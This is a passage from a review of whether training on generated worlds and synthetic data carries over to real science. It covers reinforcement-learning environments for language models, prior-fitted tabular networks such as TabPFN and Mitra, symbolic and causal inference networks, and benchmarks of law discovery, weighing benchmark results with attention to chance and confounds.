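The VHD-Play model also did better on three benchmarks that share no worlds or tools with its training. The largest gain was on a simulated year of running online shops, where its average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844. Before training, the model went bankrupt in one of its five runs. Several of the VHD-Play researchers also built this benchmark. On an outside test of calling software functions over several turns, the average rose from 61.3 to 64.1, and a score for travel plans rose from 0.700 to 0.794. All three tests reward careful action over many steps, which is also what the training mostly taught.

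On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Lorup's model answered 155 correctly before expert iteration in his worlds and 156 after it. There was no apparent loss of general scientific knowledge or reasoning, but no sign of a broader benefit either.

Larger collections of tasks have produced broader gains, though most of these tasks aren't induction. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters on one area at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks also improved performance in algebra and geometry. Training on Reasoning Gym's mathematical tasks raised the score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by nearly ten points, but hardly changed the score on easier school problems. The gain on MATH is transfer between similar skills, because the training tasks and the competition problems both require exact calculation.

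Zeng and colleagues tested *RLVE* on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning. Training on all 400 environments raised the model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. Models trained on more environments also did better on held-out ones. This fits Lorup's study, where transfer appeared only after he widened the range of families.

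*SLR*, the generator of train puzzles by Helff and colleagues, is the library closest to induction. Training on its puzzles in order of difficulty roughly doubled an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on new puzzles from the same family. The researchers also reported gains on established reasoning benchmarks. Because the check accepts any rule that separates the listed trains, the doubling shows only that the model got better at finding a rule that fits in this family of puzzles.

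In *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a model sets its own problems as well as solving them. It writes short Python programs, and an interpreter runs them to obtain the answers. The model then practises three tasks:

- deduction, or predicting what a program returns for a given input;
- abduction, or finding an input that produces a given output;
- induction, or writing the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

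In an induction task, the solver sees some of the examples and a short description and writes a program, which the interpreter tests on the remaining examples. This checks the program's predictions on only a few inputs, so a program that is wrong on other inputs can pass.

The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. A problem that it always or never solves earns nothing, and any other problem earns 1 minus the success rate. For example, a problem that it solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves in seven earns 0.125. The rule excludes exactly the problems from which the model would learn nothing over a group of attempts. It also adjusts the difficulty of new problems to the solver's ability, so a designer doesn't have to define levels.

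Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model without any problems written by people, and its average score rose by about 15 points on mathematics tests and 5 points on coding tests. The model did worse in mathematics when they left out the induction tasks than when they used all three kinds of task. Practice at inferring programs therefore seems to have helped with problems that have no hidden program, although the greater variety of training tasks might explain the gain instead.

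## Networks trained on simulated data and applied to real measurements

The language models in the last section learned by trial and error, and researchers tested them mostly in other simulations or on written questions. Smaller networks offer more direct evidence about whether training on simulated data carries over to real measurements. These networks train on millions of generated datasets, each with its own hidden rule, and learn to predict values that the training program holds back. They can then process a real dataset, such as a table of patients, as if the generator had produced it.

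### Predicting a value the program holds back

For each training example, the generator draws a rule φ from the prior. It uses φ to produce a table D of labelled rows and one further row with inputs x and label y. The network receives D and x and gives a probability q(y | x, D) to every possible label. Its loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\varphi,\,D,\,x,\,y}\bigl[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\bigr],$$

so it loses little when it gave the true label a high probability and a great deal when it gave it a low one. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced networks trained this way in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022), and called them prior-data fitted networks.

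Take a generator with only two rules, for tables with a single input x between 0 and 10. Under rule A the label is 1 when x is above 5, and under rule B it is 1 when x is above 8. The generator draws A 70% of the time and flips each label with probability 10%. Suppose the labelled rows are x = 2 and 4 with label 0, and x = 9 and 10 with label 1. Both rules fit these rows equally well, so A still has probability 0.7. For a new row at x = 7, A gives label 1 with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the overall chance of a 1 is

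$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66.$$

A network that outputs 0.66 has an expected loss of 0.64 (using natural logarithms). A network that outputs 0.9 overstates the probability of the more likely rule and has an expected loss of 0.85, because its loss is large whenever B is the true rule.

The same holds for any prior. For a given table and input, let p(y | x, D) be the true frequency of each label among all the generated cases that look like this one. The expected loss is then

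$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\log q(y \mid x, D) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term is the entropy of the labels, which the network can't change. The second measures how far q is from p, and it is zero only when they are equal. If x by itself carries no information about the rule, the best possible network therefore answers

$$q^*(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\varphi} p(y \mid x, \varphi)\, p(\varphi \mid D),$$

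which is the Bayesian prediction, averaged over all rules according to how probable the table makes them. In the example neither rule ever gives 0.66, and the loss never asks which rule is true. A fifth row at x = 6 with label 1 would raise the probability of A to 0.95 and the prediction to 0.86, still without the network having to state a rule.

### TabPFN on ordinary tables

The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN. To make a table, its generator draws a random graph whose arrows determine which quantities influence which. It feeds random numbers into the graph's starting points, and each arrow transforms them with a small neural network, a decision tree or a function that sorts numbers into categories, then adds noise. Some points become the columns of the table and another becomes the label. The generator also deletes some values and distorts others, so that the network learns to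 handle missing values. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it once on about 100 million such tables and no real ones, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

The researchers then tested TabPFN on 29 real classification datasets and 28 real regression datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In each test, the network received 90% of the rows with their labels and predicted the labels of the rest. The best of the other methods at default settings was CatBoost, which builds decision trees separately for each dataset. On a scale that gives the best method on each dataset 1 and the worst 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 in classification and CatBoost 0.752. After both were tuned, they scored 0.952 and 0.822 in classification, and 0.968 and 0.875 in regression.

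That scale magnifies small gaps. The underlying measure for classification was the ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the best and worst methods on a dataset have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80, a gap of 0.187 on the scale is less than 0.02 in AUC. Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *MITRA*, compared the methods on 137 real classification datasets without rescaling. The average AUC was 0.901 for an ensemble of TabPFN's predictions and 0.888 for CatBoost, a real but modest advantage for TabPFN.

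All of these scores measure predictive fit. Nobody knows the causal graph behind most real tables, and TabPFN doesn't output one. In one demonstration, Hollmann and colleagues gave it the positions of 1,000 photons from a double-slit experiment, in which light waves passing through two slits interfere and form bright and dark bands. TabPFN predicted the pattern in 1.2 seconds, but it returned only a probability density, without the physical explanation.

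### Which rules to put in the prior

Since the generator supplies everything the network learns before it meets a real table, the choice of prior should matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained one network on each of six priors and tested every network on data from all six, as well as on real tables. One prior used causal graphs like TabPFN's. The others used decision trees or collections of them as hidden rules. These are the average AUCs for three of the priors:

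| Trained on | Tested on causal graphs | Tested on extra trees | Tested on directly sampled forests | Tested on real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 0.830 | 0.751 | 0.960 | 0.857 |
| Extra trees | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.975 | 0.847 |
| Directly sampled forests | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.984 | 0.849 |

Causal graphs were the best single prior for real tables. Directly sampled forests came second, but a network trained on causal graphs could already predict their data with an AUC of 0.960, so they added little. The same network was much worse at predicting data from extra trees, which are collections of decision trees with randomised splits. Adding extra trees to the causal graphs raised the score on real tables to 0.866, compared with 0.862 for adding the forests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a prior should work well alone, be hard to overfit, and contain rules that the rest of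 the mixture doesn't cover.

Their final model, Mitra, mixes all six priors, although a mixture of three scored slightly higher (0.870 against 0.868). They kept the other three to represent the tree family more completely, and found that the full mixture needed fewer labelled rows. Mitra came first on the 137 real datasets, with an average AUC of 0.905, but only after they continued training it on the labelled rows of each target table. Without that step, its ensemble scored 0.896, below TabPFN's 0.901. They had also used real tables from one of the test collections to judge the priors, so their choice of priors wasn't independent of the test data, though Mitra also led on the two other collections.

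Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, isolated the prior more strictly. They trained the same small network for the same number of steps on each of 12 priors and changed nothing else. Some priors drew each table from a single family of mechanisms, such as neural networks, trees or time series. A "hybrid" prior joined several families within one table, so that the output of a tree might feed a smooth curve. Further modules added realism, such as missing values and extreme outliers, or made the unlabelled rows differ from the labelled ones. The tests used 52 real classification tasks from two collections:

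| Prior | AUC on 21 TabArena tasks | AUC on 31 OpenML tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First TabPFN generator | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICLv2 generator | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Single mechanisms | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Single mechanisms, strong realism | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Hybrid mechanisms | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Single and hybrid mechanisms | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Single and hybrid, strong realism | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| Single and hybrid, shifted rows | 0.819 | 0.806 |

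Varying the mechanisms improved transfer the most. Realism helped a great deal when the mechanisms were simple. When hybrid mechanisms were already present, realism slightly lowered the AUC on TabArena and clearly lowered it on OpenML, and shifted rows also lowered both scores. Bouadi and colleagues claim in the abstract that each ingredient contributes independently, but the results in the table don't support this. They suspect that the network had too little training to learn everything at once.

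Training used only 40,000 synthetic tables per prior, 1/2,500 of what TabPFN received. The small network trained on tables from the first TabPFN generator scored barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, yet the fully trained network from that generator averaged 0.860 on the small tables in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The experiment therefore shows which priors a small network learns from quickly, and a long training run might rank them differently.

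### Matching the right property of the data

Synthetic data can also differ from real data in ways that matter for one network but not for another. In *Structure, Dimensionality, and Distribution Shape*, Bae and Cha (2026) generated sets of time series in which they could separately control how strongly the series depended on each other, how many independent sources drove them, and whether their values had a bell-shaped or a spiky distribution. They pretrained two networks on such data. They then kept the first network fixed and used real data only to train a simple classifier on its outputs, but continued training all of the second network on real recordings.

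The first network, PatchTST, rescales every window of a series to the same average and spread. When pretrained on about 10,000 synthetic windows, it reached an accuracy of 0.842 on 22 real classification datasets, compared with 0.808 when pretrained on 1,776 windows of real economic data and 0.805 without pretraining. Synthetic and real data gave about the same accuracy when the number of windows was equal, so the advantage of the synthetic collection came from its larger size.

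The second network, POYO+, receives unscaled recordings of neurons that light up when active and infers the orientation of a striped pattern on a screen. Real recordings of this kind have long quiet stretches and sharp spikes. Pretraining on synthetic recordings with matching spikes gave an accuracy of 0.407, compared with 0.302 for no pretraining. Pretraining on all the real recordings gave 0.386, and the difference between this and 0.407 may be due to chance. Bell-shaped synthetic recordings gave 0.353, and accuracy varied much more between runs.

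Bae and Cha emphasise that pretraining on bell-shaped synthetic data and a few real sessions made the network 27% worse than no pretraining. Most of that loss also occurred with the real sessions alone, which gave 0.239, compared with 0.220 for the combination. Adding spiky synthetic recordings to the same sessions instead gave 0.343. The spiky generator was calibrated on a real session, so it still needed some real measurements.

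### Mixing in real tables

Several newer networks no longer rely on synthetic tables alone. Grabocka (2026), in *FTFM*, trained a network first on synthetic tables with 1,024 rows, then on an equal mixture of synthetic and real tables with up to 16,384 rows, and finally on still larger tables. Its average error on 38 real datasets, none of which were used in training, fell from 0.169 after the first stage to 0.162 after the second and 0.161 after the third. The final version beat the first on 30 of the 38. But the second stage added real tables, larger tables and 200,000 more updates all at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

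In *GeneICL*, Bohl, Theus and colleagues (2026) built a network to predict clinical outcomes from gene expression, which records how active each of about 20,000 genes is in a sample. They fitted a generative model to 547,829 real expression profiles, used it to produce new ones, and labelled these using random functions. The inputs thus resembled data from real patients, but the rules linking them to outcomes were invented. Trained on this data, the network explained an average of 27.1% of the variance across 25 real regression tasks. The figure was 23.8% with a general-purpose synthetic prior and 24.8% when the original real profiles replaced the generated ones.

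The same changes made almost no difference on 27 classification tasks, where the average AUCs were 0.741, 0.737 and 0.735. A tuned linear model also came close, with an AUC of 0.735 in classification and 26.2% of the variance explained in regression. Bohl and colleagues ask whether small groups of patients contain little more that any method could find. Their tests also drew the labelled and unlabelled patients from the same study, which avoids the differences in equipment and procedure that patients from another hospital would introduce.

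### Tables on which older methods still win

Averages over many datasets can hide the kinds of table that a prior leaves out. Grabocka compared his network with others on the 98 classification datasets of BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tables collected over time and tables whose rows fall into groups. RealMLP and CatBoost train from scratch on each table. The other three are pretrained networks. The entries are places among 29 methods, and a dataset can count in several rows:

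| Kind of table | Datasets | FTFM | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | RealMLP | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Large | 13 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 1 | 5 |
| Collected over time | 10 | 17 | 9 | 19 | 1 | 4 |
| Rows in groups | 11 | 7 | 22 | 16 | 2 | 5 |
| Columns with very many categories | 21 | 15 | 7 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 98 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

The pretrained networks do best on tiny tables, where there is little data to learn from and a good prior helps most. They fall far behind on several other kinds of table, and Grabocka notes that his prior contained no tables with time, groups or very many categories. Table size may also explain some of the drop, and ten or eleven datasets is a small sample.

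Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, tested TabPFN 2.5 against 12 conventional methods on 12 medical tasks, from hereditary hearing loss to cancer survival. The best conventional method beat it on 10 of the tasks, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. They suggest that synthetic tables may not capture the noise and irregularity of clinical data, but didn't test this.

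The comparison put TabPFN at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked its opponent for each task after seeing all the scores. If 13 methods were equally good, each would win about one task in 13, and TabPFN won two in 12. Some of the datasets were also large, with up to 139,528 patients, and the researchers say that limits on rows and columns kept TabPFN from using them fully. Of the 21 earlier clinical comparisons they list, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured conventional methods and seven had mixed results.

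### Networks that write down the rule

A designer has access to the generator's hidden rule, so they can also train a network to output that rule. The loss becomes −log q(φ | D), and by the same argument as before, the best network assigns each rule its probability given the data. For the four labelled rows in the earlier example, it would assign probability 0.7 to "above 5" and 0.3 to "above 8".

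Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues did this for formulas in *End-to-End Symbolic Regression with Transformers* (2022). They sampled random formulas, computed data points from them, and trained a network to read the points and write the formula symbol by symbol, including its constants. An ordinary optimiser then adjusts the constants. The loss compares symbols, so if the generator wrote x·(x + 3), the network is penalised for writing x·x + 3·x, even though the two are equal.

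SRBench, a standard test for such methods that La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues published in 2021, has two parts. One uses data simulated from known formulas, so a program can check whether a method recovers them. The other uses datasets with no known formula, so the program can measure only how well a method's formula fits and how long it is. Historical data allow both checks, because scientists now agree on the underlying formula. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), Cranmer asked several programs to rediscover laws such as Kepler's and Hubble's from original or imitated measurements. A transformer pretrained on synthetic formulas was one of the two methods that recovered the fewest. Cranmer wrote one of the competing programs, PySR, which searches for formulas by evolution and needs no pretraining. The test still suggests that random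 formulas include few like the ones scientists end up with.

Networks that infer causal graphs face a harder problem with real data. AVICI, by Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022), and CSIvA, by Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022), learn from random graphs and data simulated from them, then predict the graph behind a new dataset. Averaging can again produce an answer that isn't a rule. If the data fit "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equally well, a network that scores every arrow separately gives each a probability of 50%. If the two arrows are treated as independent, there is a 25% chance that both exist and a 25% chance that neither does, though neither outcome is possible. CSIvA avoids this by deciding the arrows one after another, and AVICI's training penalises loops.

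Lorch and colleagues tested AVICI on simulated gene-expression data. Ke and colleagues used graphs from real studies, including one of signalling proteins in human immune cells, but their observations were also simulated. The original protein measurements, which Sachs and colleagues published in 2005, are the usual test for causal methods on real data. Methods are scored against a network that biologists assembled from earlier experiments. If a method adds an arrow to that network, the method may be wrong or the biologists may have missed an interaction, so the score measures agreement with experts.

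ODEFormer, by d'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues (2023), takes a noisy trajectory of a system that changes over time and outputs differential equations that could have produced it. An equation that fits one trajectory can still be wrong for other starting points. For example, if x decays from 1 towards 0, then x′ = −x fits, but so does a law that is the same up to x = 1 and becomes x′ = −x² above it. Starting from x = 2, the first law gives an initial rate of change of −2 and the second gives −4. The researchers therefore also tested the equations from new starting points. This is easy for their 63 benchmark systems, which are all simulated, but a recorded epidemic can't be restarted with a different number of cases.

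*Foundation Inference Models for Markov Jump Processes* (Berghaus, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that infers how often a system jumps between a few hidden states. The researchers applied it without further training to laboratory recordings of an ion channel, a protein that opens and closes to let charged particles into a cell. Its results were about as good as those of models fitted directly to the same data. The channel's true rates are unknown, so the researchers could compare the network's estimates only with those of other methods.

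### Short programs for sound, text and DNA

The KoLMogorov Test (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare direct comparison between synthetic and real data. A language model is given a sequence and tries to write the shortest program that prints it. A program can always print the sequence symbol by symbol, so it counts as a success only if it is shorter than the data. Researchers can therefore partly check a proposed rule even when nobody knows the true one, by confirming that the program reproduces the sequence exactly and measuring its length. They can't confirm that it is the shortest, since no program can compute that length in general.

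The sequences came from random synthetic programs and from real audio, text and DNA. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B did poorly on both kinds. Models trained on the synthetic programs compressed new synthetic sequences better than earlier methods did, but these gains carried over poorly to the real sequences. This result is more discouraging than TabPFN's, but the task is also stricter, because a program must reproduce every accidental detail of a recording, whereas TabPFN can spread its prediction over many rules and tolerate noise.

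### Confident answers outside the prior

The earlier example with two cutoffs shows how a network can be wrong and certain at the same time. Suppose a real table has 100 rows spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the true label is 1 whenever x is above 7, without any noise. The prior contains only the cutoffs 5 and 8. Rule A is wrong on the 20 rows between 5 and 7, and rule B on the 10 rows between 7 and 8. Under the assumed noise of 10%, each additional mismatch makes a rule nine times less likely, so the odds in favour of B are

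$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 9^{10} \approx 1.5 \text{ billion to one.}$$

At x = 7.5 the best possible network therefore gives label 1 a probability of only 0.10, although the label there is always 1 and the table contains ten nearby rows with that label. The network treats those rows as noise, and more data of the same kind would only raise the probability it gives to B.

This network has minimised its loss perfectly. Its errors come from the prior, and a generator that drew cutoffs anywhere between 0 and 10 would remove them. This is one reason more varied mechanisms help on real tables. A second kind of failure occurs when a real dataset is unlike anything the generator produces. The network still gives an answer, but the loss does not constrain that answer. Li and Teng's error bound, mentioned earlier, doesn't apply here, because it requires every rule encountered in use to make up some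 minimum share of the training data.

Scientists have studied both problems in simulation-based inference, in which a network learns from a simulator's output to estimate the simulator's unknown settings, such as the infection rate in a model of an epidemic. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) tested such networks on data that departed from the simulator in various ways and found that the departures could badly damage the estimates. They also tried several remedies, but none prevented failure in every case.

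With a network for tables, users can hold back some real labels and count the mistakes, which in the cutoff example would quickly expose the errors between 7 and 8. An estimated infection rate or causal graph usually has no such labels to test it against. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, therefore proposed checking the data before trusting the answer. They train the network to compress simulated datasets into summaries that follow a known distribution, then flag any real dataset whose summary falls far outside it.

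Such a check depends on what the summary retains. In the cutoff example, rule B disagrees with 10 of the 100 labels, the number of errors expected from the generator's noise. A summary that recorded only the number of disagreements would not reveal a problem, but one that also recorded their positions would show that all ten lie between 7 and 8.

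## Whether language models' gains carry over to real science

A language model that has practised in generated worlds might learn a general way of investigating. In both generated worlds and laboratories, the investigator has to think of several explanations, find an observation that would distinguish between them, and drop any explanation that the evidence contradicts. A model that has learned to test (1, 2, 9) instead of (1, 3, 5) could apply the same reasoning when choosing between two drug doses. Generated worlds may also be the only place to practise this on a large scale, because nobody can mark most conclusions drawn from real data.

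One argument against transfer is that a generated world supplies information that scientists have to find for themselves. Its instructions list the variables, the permitted experiments and the scoring rule, and often the possible forms of the answer. A chemist with an unexpectedly slow reaction has to decide whether humidity, the age of the catalyst or the supplier matters at all, and the cause may be something she never recorded. A list of possible rules helps a great deal. Lorup tried two harder levels in which several factors combined and the instrument drifted. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 16 worlds by searching every structure the task allowed, which a scientist can't do when nobody has listed the possible structures.

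Habits from clean worlds can also be wrong in a laboratory. Suppose a scientist is 95% sure of a hypothesis and gets a reading that contradicts it. In a world without noise, that reading would refute the hypothesis. In her laboratory, a true hypothesis meets a contradictory reading 5% of the time because of faulty measurements, and a false one does so 50% of the time. The odds in favour of the hypothesis fall from 19 to

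$$19 \times \frac{0.05}{0.50} = 1.9,$$

which is still a probability of 66%. A second, independent contradiction would lower it to 16%. She should therefore repeat the measurement before giving up the hypothesis, and check the instrument, since one bad thermometer could cause both readings. A generator can include faulty readings, as some of Lorup's group-testing worlds do, but those worlds tell the solver how many to expect.

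### A laboratory-trained model on other laboratory work

Lorup ran the most direct test of transfer so far, using the nine-billion-parameter model he had trained by reinforcement learning on replication worlds. Training more than tripled the model's success on new worlds of the same family. He also tested it on a broader set of 632 laboratory tasks, made up of 360 multi-step data-analysis projects and 272 decisions about experimental design. The overall score on this set rose from 0.501 to 0.605, with gains on both kinds of task.

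The gain came from the model finishing more tasks. Training raised the share of tasks it answered in the required format and within the length limit from 81.3% to 97.6%. On the 505 tasks that both versions answered, accuracy was 0.645 before training and 0.642 after. A laboratory would prefer the model that finishes more often, but these figures are no evidence that it reasons better about data. The tasks also use the same statistics software as the training worlds, so they differ only modestly from those worlds.

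Two smaller tests used real data. One has seven items. The other has 38 workflows built from three experiments in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, in which scientists repeated published cancer research. Each workflow asks what counts as an independent observation, whether the original claim holds and how large the next experiment should be, and most also ask whether to exclude any data. Lorup had decided in advance to judge each run by its version after 16 updates, but he also tested earlier ones:

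| Version | Broader laboratory tasks | Real-data items (of 7) | Replication workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.501 | 6 | 0.447 |
| Replication worlds, 12 updates | 0.628 | 6 | 0.586 |
| Replication worlds, 16 updates | 0.605 | 4 | 0.454 |
| Two families, 12 updates | 0.596 | 6 | 0.658 |
| Two families, 16 updates | 0.609 | 5 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for comparison | 0.849 | 6 | 0.895 |

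The version trained for 16 updates on replication worlds solved two fewer of the seven real-data items than the starting model. Lorup had allowed a loss of at most one, so the trained version failed his check, although seven items are too few to tell whether the training did harm or the drop was chance. The trained version did no better than the starting model on the workflows.

The version from four updates earlier scored 0.586 on the workflows. Over those four updates, the model's workflow score fell by 0.13 while it kept improving on new replication worlds. The model may have become too specialised in replication worlds, or the scores may vary this much from one version to the next, and a single training run can't show which. Picking the 0.586 afterwards as the measure of transfer would be wrong, especially as all 38 workflows come from three experiments. The model trained on two families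 scored higher on the workflows at both points, which is weak evidence that variety helps.

Lorup also registered a locked test on complete workflows built from public replication data, but he had not read its results when he published in November 2026. The test mainly compares the two trained models, which would show whether mixing families helps. He would also have to score the starting model to find out whether training in worlds helps at all.

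### From simulated pulleys to Olympiad problems

Transfer looks better when the test consists of written problems. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) trained language models on questions generated with the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their program randomly connects parts such as blocks and pulleys, simulates the result, and turns a recorded quantity into a question, such as how fast block A is moving after three seconds. The model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulated value.

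Some questions can be answered with a shortcut. For example, if a block rests on a wedge, a model may get the right number by treating the two as one body. The program therefore reruns the simulation with one part of the scene removed at a time, or with parts glued together, and discards the question if the answer stays the same. This filter removed about 15% of the questions.

The researchers then tested the models on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad and 512 from an Indian textbook. These are the percentages solved:

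| Model | Olympiad, before | Olympiad, after | Textbook, before | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8 | 25.2 | 50.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1 | 20.5 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 15.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 39.5 |

A five-point gain on the Olympiad set is only about four more problems solved, but all five models improved on both sets. It is less clear what they learned. Some of the gain may come from working through problems at greater length, which other training could also teach. Qwen3-30B's answers got longer as its accuracy rose during training, and Qwen2.5-32B also improved on mathematics tests.

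These problems are also very different from scientific data. An Olympiad problem gives the masses, the angles and what to neglect, and the solver applies laws it already knows, which is deduction rather than induction. Prabhudesai and colleagues also generate reversed questions, such as which mass would give block A a certain speed, but the solver still only has to find one unknown number in a known law. The experiment shows that practice in a simulator can help with problems written by people, but it doesn't test whether a model can find a rule in measurements.

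### Real data and altered laws side by side

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 118 research problems in six disciplines, each in two settings. In the real setting, the model receives existing data and proposes a formula. In one problem, the data are optical measurements of 11 crystals, and the researchers test the formula on three others. Nobody knows the true law, so they compare the formula with the best published one. A formula that predicts the held-out data as well as the published one gets 50 points, and one that predicts them perfectly gets 100. A language model separately checks whether the formula meets scientific requirements taken from the literature.

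In the parallel setting, the hidden law is a new variant of a published formula. A formula for how strongly an earthquake shakes the ground might gain a term for the energy that rock absorbs along the way. The researchers fit the variant to the real data and build a simulator with similar scatter, which makes these worlds more realistic than *NewtonBench*'s altered textbook laws. The model chooses which measurements to make. It gets 50 points for stating only the published form and 100 for the complete new structure. These are average scores for eight of the models:

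| Model | Real data: fit | Real data: validity | Altered law: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 40.6 | 74.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

Models that fit real data well also tend to recover altered laws (r = 0.83 across models). But for GPT-6, success on a problem in one setting barely predicts success on the same problem in the other (r = 0.06). GPT-5.5 beat the published formula on real measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide but found only the general trend in the altered version. On a problem about how glass and crystals bend light, it did worse than the published formula on real data but recovered the altered law completely.

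GPT-6 scored 14.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 at recovering altered laws, but on real data it gained only 1.2 points for fit and 1.1 for validity, both small enough to be chance. One possible reason is that measurement noise limits how far any formula can improve on a good published one, so better reasoning may barely improve the fit.

A good fit was also a poor guide to validity. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models whose formulas for the same problem fitted unequally well. The better-fitting formula was the more valid one in 53.6% of pairs (counting ties as half), barely better than chance. In a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Training on real data with a reward for fit alone could therefore encourage formulas that scientists would reject.

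They found that the weaker models came up with formulas about as good as those of the leading models but then submitted worse ones. This weakness looks easier to correct by training in generated worlds, where the verifier can score every candidate, so a training program could reward the model for choosing its best one.

*SciGame* also pairs original laws with altered ones, but both run in noise-free simulators, so even its "real" world contains no real measurements. It uses 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. In one test, nine models received four preset observations and had to find the relation without a list of candidates. Averaging the models' individual scores gives these shares of exactly recovered formulas:

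| Source of the relation | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Classical laws | 52% | 0% |
| Papers from 2026 | 17% | 9% |

The averages quoted in the study's text are somewhat higher, but the pattern is the same. The researchers suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting altered ones. Familiarity does help with the originals. Without any observations, GPT-6 Astra got a prediction score of 0.64 out of 1 on the classical laws, compared with 0.32 on the recent ones. But the altered laws may also be inherently harder, because many add nonlinear terms or interactions between inputs, and four observations may not be enough to identify these additions.

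With eight preset observations, three models predicted 47% to 65% of the altered recent relations within the permitted error, an easier standard than exact recovery. When the same models chose their own experiments, they reached only 28% to 35% within eight steps. Better experimental design could close this gap, and models can be trained in it using generated worlds. A test of transfer should avoid well-known science, such as the classical laws on which scores were high, because a model can succeed there from memory.

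Both studies measure how existing models perform in two settings, but neither trains a model in one setting and tests it in the other. The correlation across models could therefore arise because larger or better-trained models do better in general, even if skill with altered laws does not transfer to real data.

### Training on real datasets

Another approach is to train on real data, even though the correct answers are less certain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, built training tasks from public scientific datasets. A language model proposes hypotheses for each dataset from a library of statistical templates. A program then runs a reference analysis for each hypothesis and keeps only those that give a result it can check. The model in training receives a hypothesis and the data, analyses the data in code over several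 turns, and submits its findings.

Behind each task is a hidden graph of the steps a sound analysis should contain, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking its assumptions. Ten domain experts reviewed how the researchers built these graphs. If a task has N required steps, each correct step earns

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

and so does a valid final submission. With four steps, a model that inspects the data and fits the right model but goes no further gets 0.4. A pass-or-fail reward would give it nothing. Xu and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked examples and then used these step rewards for reinforcement learning. They report that it reached the best results to date on benchmarks of hypothesis-driven data analysis. By itself, that result doesn't show how much the real data contributed, as opposed to the examples or the step rewards.

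This method gives the model practice with the variables and measurement errors of real datasets. But its verifier checks agreement with the reference analysis, which may be wrong. If that analysis missed a hidden common cause, as it could in Lorup's example of humidity and growth, the model would be rewarded for repeating the mistake. The method also gives the model its hypothesis, so the model doesn't practice forming one, which is an important part of discovery.

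Working scientific software can provide a firmer reference. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns 27 scientific codebases into 2,812 tasks. Most give the model working code with a fault added, and the model must restore the correct numerical results. The researchers report gains on unseen repair tasks and on selected general benchmarks. These gains are transfer from real scientific material, but almost every task involves repairing or rebuilding a known method, and none built so far requires finding a new law.

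### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with three copies of the same model. Researchers would train the first on generated worlds, the second on real datasets with reference analyses, and the third on something else, such as more mathematics and coding. All three would need the same amount of training, the same tools and the same length limits.

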